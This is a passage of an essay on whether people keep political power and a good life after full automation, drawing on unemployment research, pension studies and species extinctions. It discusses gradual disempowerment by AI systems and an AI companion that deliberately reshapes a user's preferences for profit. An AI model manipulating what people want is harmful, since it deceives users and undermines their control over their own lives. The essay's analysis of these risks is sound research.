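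But pensioners live among workers who expect to need pensions themselves, and who might have to support their parents if pensions fell. Many voters also feel that pensioners earned their pensions by working. After full automation, there would be no workers expecting to retire, and eventually nobody who had ever earned a pension.

People who have never been able to work are a closer comparison. An adult with a severe disability can usually vote, but taxpayers don't expect her to work later and don't see her benefits as delayed pay. Rich democracies still support people in her position, which is evidence that governments care about more than usefulness. They generally have much less political influence than pensioners, but there are also far fewer of them, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from never having worked.

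After full automation, nearly every voter would live on something other than wages, so there would be no majority of workers to resent paying for them. Their opponents would be the people who owned or commanded the machines. When a parliament raises pensions today, officials pay the money and courts make sure they do, and those officials and judges expect pensions themselves. In an automated state, machines would do this work, and a vote would matter only if they carried out the result.

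### How long institutions can last by themselves

Constitutions and elections wouldn't disappear as soon as human workers became unnecessary. Institutions often outlive the conditions that produced them, although they may lose their real power. Britain's hereditary peers lost their veto over most laws in 1911, but most of them kept their seats in Parliament until 1999. Kulveit and colleagues describe how voters could lose power in a similar way. Politicians would still win elections and sign bills, but AI systems would draft the bills, advise on which ones to pass and explain what existing laws meant.

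Drago and Laine accept that institutions have inertia, but they think incentives outweigh it in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed nearly all societies towards strict hierarchy, and that industry later favoured states whose citizens were educated and freer. They also cite work by McInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power became less concentrated. AI weapons might concentrate power as bronze did if only a few states and companies could make them.

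These examples support the claim about direction, but the changes often took centuries. A democracy that lasted another 200 years by inertia would still be worth a great deal to the people living in it.

The greater danger may be that a lost democracy would never return. Suppose a country's democracy has a 0.5 percent chance of collapsing each year and, once collapsed, a 2 percent chance of recovering each year. In the long run, the country is a democracy 80 percent of the time, because 2/(2 + 0.5) is 0.8. If recovery becomes impossible but the risk of collapse stays the same, the country has a 61 percent chance of remaining a democracy for a century and only an 8 percent chance of remaining one for five centuries. Kulveit and colleagues point out that oppressive systems have so far depended on people and eventually failed if they didn't meet basic human needs. An automated dictatorship might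 not depend on people, so it might survive without meeting those needs.

Drago and Laine also argue that a country that taxed AI to support its people could fall behind competitors that didn't. How far it fell behind would depend on how much that support cost. Suppose two countries each invest a third of their output and grow at 10 percent a year, and one then diverts part of its investment to its citizens. If growth falls in proportion to investment, the generous country ends up as follows.

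| Share of output diverted to people | Growth | Size after 50 years, relative to the other country |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7% | 87% |
| 10% | 7% | 25% |

Diverting a tenth of output to support people would be ruinous in an arms race, but diverting a hundredth might be manageable. As output grew, a fixed standard of living would require a smaller share of it each year. Competition therefore threatens people most early on, or if they want their income to grow as fast as the economy.

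### AI that represents people

Drago and Laine hope that AI aligned with individual users could help ordinary people keep some control. A personal AI could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, explain how it would affect its user, and organise a response with a million other AIs. Such an AI would remove a large obstacle to popular politics, since most people don't have time to follow what their government is doing.

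A personal AI that bargains on someone's behalf can use only the leverage that person has. A union has leverage over an employer because the workers can strike. If nobody needs a person's work, taxes or purchases, their AI could threaten that they will vote against the government, but it would have few other threats to make. It might also have to argue against a company's AI with a thousand times as much compute.

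Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system in government and business do what its operator wants won't be enough to keep those institutions honest or preserve people's influence. A company's AI might lobby for lower taxes, a ministry's AI might save money by making benefits harder to claim, and a news site's AI might choose whatever stories hold people's attention. People would lose influence even though all three systems were doing what their operators wanted.

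A better proposal is to give AI systems limits that no operator can override. Some soldiers refuse to fire on protesters, and designers could build that refusal into every military robot. This would protect people even if their work was worthless, so it is a serious answer to the claim that people must lose influence when they stop being useful. But Kulveit and colleagues note that AI appeals to governments partly because it won't challenge authority out of personal conviction, as a human official might. A government that wanted obedience would buy robots without the limits, or have the limits removed, unless citizens still had enough power to prevent it.

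### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual decline leave out how people would respond. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulating until society collapses. In both accounts, he argues, each loss makes further losses more likely and nothing counteracts them. He makes a similar criticism of a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. The model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

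Jedlička expects strong disruptions, including organised opposition and different choices by different countries. These disruptions could begin before the technology is ready. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of powerful AI could transform politics whether or not the AI arrives. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

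The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice what was happening and stop it, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. But they don't show that this influence would outweigh the resistance. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either, and he mainly wants forecasters to consider a wider range of futures. Resistance could even backfire. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which reduced the unrest and led to further advances in surveillance.

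The timing of resistance may matter more than its strength. A general strike could paralyse an economy in which machines did half the work, because the other half would stop, but it would not disrupt a fully automated one. Effective resistance would therefore have to come from people who still had jobs and expected to lose them.

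## Whether a good life requires being needed

Many people would call it an ideal life to have a good income and a vote that counts while machines do all the necessary work. Doubts about this come mostly from research on unemployed people, who tend to be unhappy, only partly because they have lost income.

### The village that lost its factory

The best-known evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of 1,486 people whose textile factory closed in 1930. According to the House of Austrian History's *The Unemployed of Marienthal*, a team of 17 researchers studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932. Migrant Knowledge (2020) describes the records they collected on 478 families and the precise time sheets they gathered for 80 people. The researchers found a "weary community", whereas socialists of the time thought of the unemployed as revolutionaries. The University of Graz's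 *The Marienthal Factory & Workers' Settlement* suggests that this surprise helped make the study famous. The finding is also evidence against the expectation that people who have already lost their jobs will lead the resistance to automation.

The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. The University of Graz's *Robert Noleman McMurry*, a 1933 account, reports that loans from the village library fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the books were free and the collection was unusually good.

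But Marienthal was also desperately poor, so it can't show what idleness does by itself. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal*, report that three quarters of the families lived on unemployment payments, which arrived every two weeks. The day before a payment, 19 of 38 schoolchildren had dry bread or nothing for lunch, compared with 2 the day after. By law, anyone who did any paid work lost their relief, and one man lost his for making a little money playing the mouth organ. A rich society that gave everyone an unconditional income would have neither this poverty nor this penalty for working.

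### Three losses that unemployment combines

Marie Jahoda argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a sense of contributing to something larger, status, and a reason to be active. She thought hobbies and volunteering could supply some of these, but rarely enough of them.

Losing a job can mean at least three different losses. A person may have nothing to do. She may have no recognised role, and so dread being asked what she does for a living. Or she may make no difference, because everything would go on just as well without her. An attendant in an automatic lift may have regular hours, colleagues and a title, even though the lift would run just as well without him. An unemployed woman who spends her days nursing her sick mother makes an enormous difference, but may still feel ashamed of having no job.

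*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies of Jahoda's theory, mostly from Australia, Europe and North America. The table gives the gaps between employed people and two other groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap of 0.94 means that the average employed person reports more status than about 83 percent of unemployed people.

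| What employed people have more of | Gap with unemployed people | Gap with retired people |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear difference |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Sense of contributing | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |

Retired people are less active than workers, see fewer people and feel less useful, but they keep nearly all their status. On average, retirement doesn't make people as unhappy as unemployment does, which suggests that being busy and useful is not what matters most.

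Students have timetables, company and goals that other people set, although nobody uses most of their essays. Their overall gap with employed people is only 0.18. A society without work could keep something like universities for adults of every age. However, Paul and colleagues note that education prepares people for jobs and imitates them, so students might find it less satisfying if no job followed.

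The same research gives some support to the view that people need to feel useful. When researchers use all five benefits and people's finances together to predict mental health, finances are the strongest predictor, followed by the sense of contributing, time structure and status. Social contact and activity add little. But these are correlations, and depression can make people feel useless just as feeling useless can make them depressed. The questionnaires also measure whether people feel useful, not whether they are, so the lift attendant might score highly as long as he didn't know how the lift worked.

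### Unemployment where it is common

Lost income doesn't explain most of unemployed people's unhappiness. *Why are the unemployed so unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed working-age men in West Germany and found that unemployment's non-financial effect on life satisfaction was much larger than the effect of the lost income. *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration* (Clark, 2006) found little evidence in three European panels that people grow used to being unemployed.

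Knabe and colleagues found that long-term unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as employed people did. They felt sadder than workers during similar activities, but they spent more of the day on activities that people enjoy. They were nevertheless less satisfied with their lives as a whole. This suggests that much of the harm comes from comparing their lives with the lives they are supposed to have.

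If so, unemployment should hurt less where many people are unemployed. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment As A Social Norm*, found this pattern in Britain. Unemployed men reported higher well-being in regions with more unemployment, and also when somebody else in their household had no job. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a social norm in Germany*, repeated the test with 23 years of German data, in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. For men, the average gap in satisfaction between the employed and the unemployed was roughly

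1.92 − 0.03 × the regional unemployment rate

so it was about 1.8 points where 5 percent were unemployed and 1.3 points where 20 percent were. If the line continued, the gap would disappear at 64 percent unemployment, well before full automation.

But there is little reason to trust the line that far, because it accounts for only 15 percent of the variation among men and no German state had an unemployment rate anywhere near 64 percent. Among women, the gap grew slightly with unemployment. In eight waves of the European Social Survey, unemployed people's satisfaction also fell further behind that of workers when local unemployment was high, perhaps because they had less hope of finding a job. High unemployment today makes joblessness less shameful but jobs harder to find. Full automation with a secure income might remove both the shame and the need to find a job, but no existing region has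 those conditions.

### Becoming a pensioner

A cleverer test follows people whose label changes from unemployed to retired while their lives stay much the same. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used German data from 1984 to 2009 on 2,115 people who retired from a job and 696 who retired after at least two years of unemployment.

| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Year before retiring | First year retired |
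|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |

The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, and their average income rose by only about 6 percent. Still, a third of the satisfaction gap between them and the workers disappeared. Hetschko and colleagues attribute this to a change of social norm. People expect an able-bodied 58-year-old to work but don't expect it of a pensioner, so an unemployed person who retires no longer falls short of what others expect.

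Among men without a long history of earlier unemployment, retirement helped the unemployed by an estimated 0.41 points more than it helped the employed, after adjusting for health, income, job search and other differences. The matching figure for women was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a poster, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report that the gain was larger for people who had not chosen when to retire, which makes it less likely that people simply retired when their lives were already improving.

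This is the most encouraging evidence for a world without work, because it shows people becoming happier without getting a job or finding a new way to be useful. But people respect pensioners partly for their lifetime of work. The Germans who qualified for early retirement through unemployment had paid into the pension system for at least 15 years. Hetschko and colleagues found that, other things equal, ending a career in unemployment did not lower satisfaction in retirement. So people may not need an unbroken record of work to enjoy a pension, but nobody has been able to test on a large scale whether they need any record at all.

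### Lottery winners

Lottery winners are the closest comparison to people receiving the dividends of an automated economy, since they get money they did nothing to earn. The much-quoted study *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) found that 22 winners were not significantly happier than 22 people who hadn't won, but a sample that small could easily have missed a real difference. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) reports a survey of a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading, though the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

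Unearned money evidently doesn't ruin people, but the evidence from lottery winners covers only people who are still needed, or who could be if they liked. Most winners go on working, and related research on Swedish lotteries found that prizes reduced earnings only modestly. A winner who gets bored can find a job, and her friends still have theirs. Trials of basic income have the same limitation.

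### Keynes and the problem of leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher. Mankind would then face its permanent problem of how to use its freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He worried about the change, writing that wealth had already deprived many well-off wives of their traditional tasks and that some had suffered nervous breakdowns as a result.

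Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week partly because he thought people would need some work to be content, and he wanted to share out what little remained. He gave less thought to what would happen if there were no work left.

Keynes roughly predicted how much incomes would grow, but he was wrong about working hours. Cowen observes that even Germans still work 30 to 32 hours a week, and that people have taken their extra leisure as longer retirements. He expects AI to continue this pattern, with years of intense work followed by a long rest. He also thinks people will have too much meaning in their lives for a long time, because they will have to rebuild every human institution around AI. For comparison, the United States took 40 years to make good use of electricity. Cowen's account is plausible for a transition that still needs people, but it barely covers life after machines can rebuild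 the institutions too.

### What Danaher and Bostrom would keep

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and that we should welcome its end. He is more worried about automation outside work. People have traditionally found meaning in producing things of value, such as discoveries, cures and just laws. If machines produce all of these, they cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world.

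Danaher considers two answers. In the Cyborg Utopia, people merge with machines to stay competitive. In the Virtual Utopia, which he prefers and which needn't involve computers, they build their lives around activities whose stakes are largely invented. He models this life on games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Danaher thinks people could still develop skill, friendship and virtue in such a life.

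In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, when people no longer need to work for a living, from deep redundancy, when they no longer need to make an effort at anything. In the deep case, a drug could keep people fit without exercise, and a machine could put a language directly into their brains. People would then lose many of their reasons for leisure activities too, since they often jog for their health and study Spanish to be able to speak it.

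Bostrom thinks much of what makes life good would survive. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences of art or nature, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Some purposes also require a particular person. For example, a robot can't keep a woman's promise to her dying father that she would tend his grave herself.

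Danaher and Bostrom both have good answers to the fear of having nothing to do. They can also explain how people might have recognised roles, since a village can honour its best fiddler even though recordings of better ones are free. But neither answer lets people make the kind of difference that a farmer or a surgeon makes now, which leaves open whether people need to.

### A researcher who can always ask the machine

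A botanist might spend three years finding out why a disease is killing olive trees, knowing from the start that a machine could give her the complete answer in a second.

If a machine can find a cure for a crop disease three harvests sooner than a researcher can, farmers will ask the machine, and her work will make no difference to them. Her research could matter to them again only if something, such as a law, made them wait for her, and they would then lose three harvests so that she could feel useful.

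The botanist still comes to understand the disease through her work, though the machine might have taught her as much in an afternoon. She also gets the experience of discovery, which she would have missed if the machine had told her the answer. People climb mountains on foot for a similar reason when they could take a cable car. But climbers don't think anyone needs them to reach the summit, while the botanist might have chosen her career to save the trees. If so, she would have succeeded at something other than what she set out to do.

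Few scientists today are irreplaceable either. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, so biology would probably have had the theory without Darwin. A hospital can usually replace a nurse who leaves, too. These people can still say that somebody had to do the job and that they did it. Under full automation they couldn't say even that, because no person would have to do the job, and people "won't be missed", in Restrepo's phrase, as a group as well as individually.

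This objection applies least to games. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still play, because nobody ever needed the moves. But games are an uncertain source of status, since a player can rise in the rankings only if another falls. People who are bad at every game would need to find respect elsewhere.

Parenthood is much more vulnerable to replacement by machines than it looks. If a machine could diagnose a child's illness better than her father could, he would be wrong to insist on doing it himself. If it also taught her more patiently and comforted her more reliably, he would be in the botanist's position, with his daughter in place of the farmers. His best reply is that she loves him in particular and would be hurt if he handed her over, but this holds only once they have bonded. An infant might bond just as strongly with a machine, so somebody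 has to decide early on that she should have human parents. I don't think the father has to prove he is the most efficient carer to justify that decision, but he can't justify it by saying she needed him to survive.

Machines threaten friendship less, because someone who wants to spend the evening with an old friend wants that friend's company, not the best available conversation. Their effect on self-chosen projects depends on whether the person wants to do the work himself or only wants it done. A man who wants to build a boat with his own hands still can. If he wants to rid the world of malaria, he should be glad that machines have already done it.

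People's children, friends and lovers could still need them even if the economy didn't need their work. Being needed in this way might be enough for a good life, and it already gives many people most of the meaning they have. But it depends on people continuing to want one another, and AI could change that too.

### When machines shape what people want

Economists usually judge welfare by what people choose, and psychologists by what people say about their lives. Both methods rely on the assumption that the way people live doesn't change the standards they use to choose or to judge their lives.

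Suppose a woman can spend her free evenings with either her choir or an AI companion. At first she rates life with the choir at 7 out of 10 and life with the companion at 5. After the companion spends a year skilfully persuading her, she rates the choir at 4 and the companion at 8. Leaving the choir is then a gain of 4 points by her new standards but a loss of 2 by her old ones. Asking her again won't settle whether she is better off, because her answer now comes from the preferences that the companion gave her.

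Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calls this a "manipulation externality". An ordinary externality is a harm someone causes without paying for it, such as factory smoke. The neighbours know they dislike the smoke, so in principle a court can work out what the factory owes them. An AI that changes what people like affects the standard the court would use. Perrier wouldn't count the change as manipulation if the woman had tried the companion herself and learned from the experience, or had read public information about it. The externality arises when another party deliberately changes how her preferences form, and no payment, rule or right covers what it has done.

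The problem weakens a common defence of redistribution. A standard theorem in economics holds that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, so it wouldn't have to decide how anyone should live. Perrier argues that this fails if AI can manipulate preferences, unless institutions can prevent the manipulation and verify that they have. They may be unable to verify it if the AI is much more capable than they are. He also allows for rights over one's own life that no quantity of goods could replace. A large basic income, for example, might not compensate someone for losing control over what she wants.

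This matters for the evidence on unemployment. The retired Germans' satisfaction rose by 0.35 points when a norm changed and almost nothing else did. That was probably a real improvement, since shame is painful and they had done nothing to deserve it. But an AI could raise the same score by teaching people to expect little company, few achievements and no say in how they are governed. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two cases using a survey that recorded only satisfaction.

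One possible test is whether people would approve of a change in their wants if they knew how it had come about. This would catch crude manipulation, but a good enough persuader could win their approval too. Governments could also compare people who use AI companions with similar people who don't, but this could show only that their wants had diverged and couldn't settle whose were better. It may be more practical to restrict who does the persuading. A company that earns money from every hour a user spends with its companion has a reason to make the user's friends seem dull. A law could forbid companies to earn money from companions this way, but citizens would have to demand it while they still objected to such persuasion.

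## How other species fared after mass extinctions and against stronger competitors

Unemployed people, pensioners and the citizens of oil states have lived in societies that still needed somebody's work, and none of them has had to share the world with something more capable than people. Other species have lived alongside more capable competitors, and writers on AI have drawn on their history for decades. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared people to the marsupials of South America. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, as *The selfish machine* recounts, calls his comparison the "Gorilla problem", because gorillas are stronger than people yet live at our mercy.

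These comparisons, which are meant to show what happens to a species when something more capable arrives, draw on very different situations. The asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs struck once, while gorillas have to live beside a stronger species permanently and a horse has an owner who decides whether it breeds. A species that survived one of these situations might not have survived another.

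### Surviving a catastrophe

Palaeontologists usually count five major mass extinctions. The worst came at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. *History is written by the victors* cites estimates that it killed about 80 percent of all species, and that the end-Cretaceous extinction 66 million years ago, which killed all the dinosaurs except birds, killed about 68 percent. The Permian figure may be too low for the sea, where *Decoupling of morphological disparity and taxic diversity* reports that only 4 to 20 percent of species survived.

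Sharks, crocodiles and many other groups lived through at least one mass extinction, but a group is much more likely to survive than a single species. Suppose 80 percent of species die at random. A group with only one species has a 20 percent chance of surviving, while a group with twenty has a 99 percent chance of keeping at least one (the chance that all twenty die is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent). Humanity is a single species with no close relatives to carry on in its place, so the 20 percent figure is the relevant one.

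Earth Magazine's *Deciphering mass extinctions* reports that a wide geographic range helps a genus survive, while groups that are specialised or live in only a few places tend to suffer heavily. By that measure people are well placed, since they live on every continent and eat almost anything. But Jablonski (2001), in *Lessons from the past*, concludes that survival in mass extinctions, though not strictly random, often had little to do with what protects species the rest of the time. Ammonites, for example, were among the most successful animals in the Cretaceous seas, and they all died out, while a few species of their relatives the nautiluses, then a minor group, are still alive.

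Some groups survived a mass extinction but dwindled afterwards. Jablonski (2002), in *Survival without recovery after mass extinctions*, calls this pattern "Dead Clade Walking" (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). He searched the record of marine genera for lineages that survived one of the five great extinctions but died out within the next five or ten million years. After four of the five, another 10 to 20 percent of the surviving genera died out in the next geological stage, a significantly higher share than in the stages before the extinction.

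Jablonski's statistics ruled out the explanation that these groups had too few species left to withstand further bad luck, according to *In Evolution Game, Survival Doesn't Equal Success* (2002), a press release from the US National Science Foundation. Many of the groups that later did best had shrunk just as much. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a later review, still describes the pattern as "widely reported but little understood". Possible causes include changes in the environment and competition between the survivors.

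Five million years is very long by human standards. A human civilisation that declined slowly and disappeared after a million years would count as a dead clade walking, but hardly anyone alive today would call that a failure. These studies are therefore more useful as a warning against mistaking survival for recovery than as a forecast of how long humanity might last.

### Persistence, abundance and dominance

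A group persists if any of its members are left. It is abundant if it has a great many members, and dominant if it takes most of the food, space or energy in a habitat. A group can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three, much as people can have high welfare but little influence, or the reverse.

| Group | Persistence | Abundance | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction | Yes | Rose | Gained on land |
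| Brachiopods after the end-Permian extinction | Yes, a few hundred species today | Fell | Lost |
| Microbes that oxygen kills | Yes | Still enormous | Lost, except where there is no oxygen |

Mammals are the most encouraging case. They had lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, and most were small. They also suffered severe losses after the asteroid impact, but within about 700,000 years the largest mammals at a well-studied site in Colorado weighed around 50 kilograms. Only a few lineages of birds survived, but there are now about 11,000 bird species. Brachiopods, shellfish that look like clams, did much worse. They covered large areas of the sea floor before the end-Permian extinction. They still exist, but clams and their relatives now have many times as many species.

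Mammals could take over because the large dinosaurs were gone. If AI took over most of the economy, it would presumably stay and keep using the land and energy that people would need to recover, so the rise of the mammals is not a reason for hope about people.

The arrival of oxygen is a closer parallel, because the oxygen stayed. The air contained hardly any for almost the first half of the Earth's history. Then microbes called cyanobacteria began to release it as a waste product of photosynthesis, and about 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air. Oxygen damages cells that have no defence against it. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died, because microbes leave few fossils, though popular accounts often call this the first mass extinction.

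Many oxygen-intolerant microbes survived in places the oxygen could not reach, and their descendants still live in mud, deep rock and the guts of animals. A cow's stomach is full of methane-producing microbes that would die in fresh air. Such organisms still exist in vast numbers, but they can no longer live on most of the Earth's surface.

The microbes' refuges have lasted because oxygen can't get in and organisms that need it can't live there, so the microbes haven't had to bargain or rely on goodwill. A comparable refuge for people would be a place where machines couldn't work or that they had no use for. Such places might exist for a while. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expects automated companies to move to cheap sites that people find too hot, dry, poisonous or remote, and later into space. But machines might still compete for farmland, since sunny, flat land suits both solar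 panels and wheat, and a refuge that supplied food might not supply antibiotics.

### The marsupials of South America

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes Moravec's best-known comparison at length. In Moravec's account, South America was full of marsupials, the mammals that include opossums and kangaroos, until a land bridge joined it to North America. Placental mammals, such as cats and deer, then came south and wiped out almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years, because they had slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing. Moravec thinks superior robots would do the same to people "in a completely free marketplace". Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, pushing prices so high that people could not afford to live.

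In his scenario, the people who starved would have been outbid, as they are in models where wages fall below the cost of living. He doesn't assume that the robots would be hostile. He also doesn't predict that this will happen soon, because governments can tax the robots to support people, "perhaps for a long while".

Fossil studies since 2010 have given good reason to doubt much of the story about marsupials, though the economic argument could be right even if that story were wrong. The best test case is the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of marsupials that included fox-like animals, a sabre-toothed hunter and species that weighed as much as 200 kilograms. Many palaeontologists long thought that northern cats and dogs had outcompeted them.

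*The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) used 352 fossils from 66 species to estimate how often new sparassodont species appeared and existing ones died out. If northern rivals caused the sparassodonts' decline, sparassodont extinctions should have risen after those rivals arrived.

| Approximate date | Event |
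|---|---|
| 17 million years ago | Sparassodont species start to die out faster than new ones appear |
| 7 million years ago | The first northern carnivores arrive, relatives of the raccoon that also eat plants, and extinctions don't speed up |
| 3 million years ago | The last sparassodonts die out |
| Later | Northern cats, dogs and weasels arrive |

Sparassodonts began to decline 10 million years before any northern carnivore reached the continent. Their most likely rivals arrived only after the sparassodonts had gone, so those rivals replaced them but did not drive them to extinction. Tarquini and colleagues also found no sign of competition with opossums or with the large flightless hunters known as terror birds. Sparassodonts did better when their prey was diverse and the climate was warm, and the rising Andes made the continent drier. These causes are hard to separate because the same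 cooling could have harmed both the predators and their prey.

The sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus* seems an especially likely case of competition, since sabre-toothed cats came from the north. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two of these cats lived. One cat preferred similar climates, but nobody has found its fossils in Argentina, the only country where *Thylacosmilus* fossils have been found. The other lived in rather different climates. They conclude that *Thylacosmilus* probably never met either cat. However, the main comparison used only 12 fossils of *Thylacosmilus*, 10 of one cat and 6 of the other, and six fossils are too few to show where a species did not live. *Diversity and disparity of sparassodonts (Metatheria)* also urges caution because sparassodont remains are rare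 and usually badly preserved.

Moravec was wrong about other parts of the story too. South America still has around 100 species of opossum, and one has spread as far north as Canada. The native mammals also included many non-marsupials, such as sloths, armadillos and several groups of hoofed animals.

He was right that the exchange ended very unequally. Nearly half of South America's present mammals have northern ancestors, while far fewer southern mammals settled in the north. In *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues traced the imbalance to unusually heavy extinctions among the southern mammals, which left fewer of them to go north. They suggested that many southern animals died out because northern carnivores may have been more efficient hunters than the native ones. If so, those animals were lost to predation rather than competition. But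 in an interview with Azar (2020), Carrillo said it was an oversimplification to call the southern mammals less competitive, and in *The puzzling history of South American mammals* he describes the reason for their disappearance as an open question.

The American exchange is therefore weak evidence for Moravec's claim. A much better example is what people have done to countless species, which he mentions in brackets in the same passage.

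### What happened when people arrived

People reached Australia around 50,000 years ago or earlier and had spread through the Americas by about 13,000 years ago. Many large mammals disappeared from both places. Australia lost almost 90 percent of its genera of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, South America about 80 percent and North America about 70 percent. Eurasia lost about a third and Africa about a fifth.

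The climate was also changing, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss people caused. The evidence from islands is clearer. Polynesians settled New Zealand around 1300, and the moa, giant flightless birds that had survived the ice ages, were extinct within about 200 years. European sailors found Steller's sea cow in the North Pacific in 1741 and had killed the last one by about 1768.

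Hunters didn't have to be greedy to wipe out large animals, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a population of giant sloths can grow by at most 3 percent a year, and hunters kill 4 percent a year. The population then shrinks by 1 percent a year. After 20 years it has fallen by 18 percent, which a hunter might mistake for bad luck. After 500 years, fewer than one sloth in a hundred is left.

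A common explanation for Africa's smaller losses is that its animals had evolved alongside human ancestors for millions of years, so they had time to become wary while the hunters were still improving. Sloths in Patagonia had no such time before they met skilled hunters. The explanation is unproven, but it suggests that how quickly a stronger species arrives may matter as much as how strong it is.

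Since then, people have taken over most of the land that large animals need. In 2023, Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science estimated the total weight of the world's mammals.

| Mammals | Million tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | 58% |
| People | 390 | 36% |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 | 4% |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 | 2% |

By their later estimates, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and domestic mammals combined. The weight of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while the combined weight of people and domestic mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes.

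Few of the people responsible disliked wild animals. Farmers wanted the land for crops and cattle, and the animals living there could not buy or defend it. This closely resembles what Moravec expects of robot industries, and it is the strongest evidence from other species that people could lose everything to a more capable rival that had no wish to harm them.

The animals that did best wanted little of what people wanted, or could live on what people threw away, as rats and cockroaches do in cities. Fernhout wrote *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (2008) in about 1992, while studying ecology and evolution. In it, he takes comfort from the hydra, a brainless pond animal about five millimetres long. Hydras have existed for at least tens of millions of years, and he sees no reason why intelligent machines would bother to exterminate them. In his worst case, people would live in the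 corners of a machine civilisation like cockroaches in a city, and the machines would use pest control when people damaged the cables.

Fernhout accepts that people are in more danger than hydras because their needs overlap more with those of machines. A hydra needs a pond, while eight billion people need a large part of the world's farmland and use energy that machines could use. Cockroaches also have an advantage over people because they breed faster than anyone can kill them.

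The computer scientist Hal Finney raised a similar hope on a mailing list in 2000. Moravec had written that long-term survival requires changing in directions one has not chosen. Finney pointed out that some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, so there might be a niche for creatures that refuse to adapt. Hanson (2000) replied that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago survive today, so the chance of finding such a niche may be small. His reply is sound, because looking only at survivors such as horseshoe crabs leaves out the species that died out.

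Mountain gorillas are one of the few large animals whose prospects have improved. Their population has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over 1,000 now, because governments, rangers and vets protect them and tourists pay to see them. Their recovery shows that a stronger species can choose to protect a weaker one. The gorillas had no part in that decision, and they couldn't stop people from reversing it.

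### Horses

Owners fed their working horses, so the horses did not have to compete for wild land. Economists use the history of these horses more than any other. Department of Agriculture figures show how quickly tractors replaced horses on American farms.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million | 25,000 |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.9 million |
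| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 4.7 million |

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines were good for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses had to cart them to and from the station. Steel ploughs and reapers made horses more productive. Anyone extrapolating from the first century of industrial machinery would have predicted a secure future for horses, and would have been right until about 1915. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model follow a similar path.

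In 1983 Leontief predicted that people would lose their role as the most important factor of production, as horses had lost theirs to tractors. The economic historian Gregory Clark explained in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some price at which farmers would have used horses, but eventually that price no longer covered the cost of feed. An electrician would be in the same position if her work saved less money on compute than she needed to live on.

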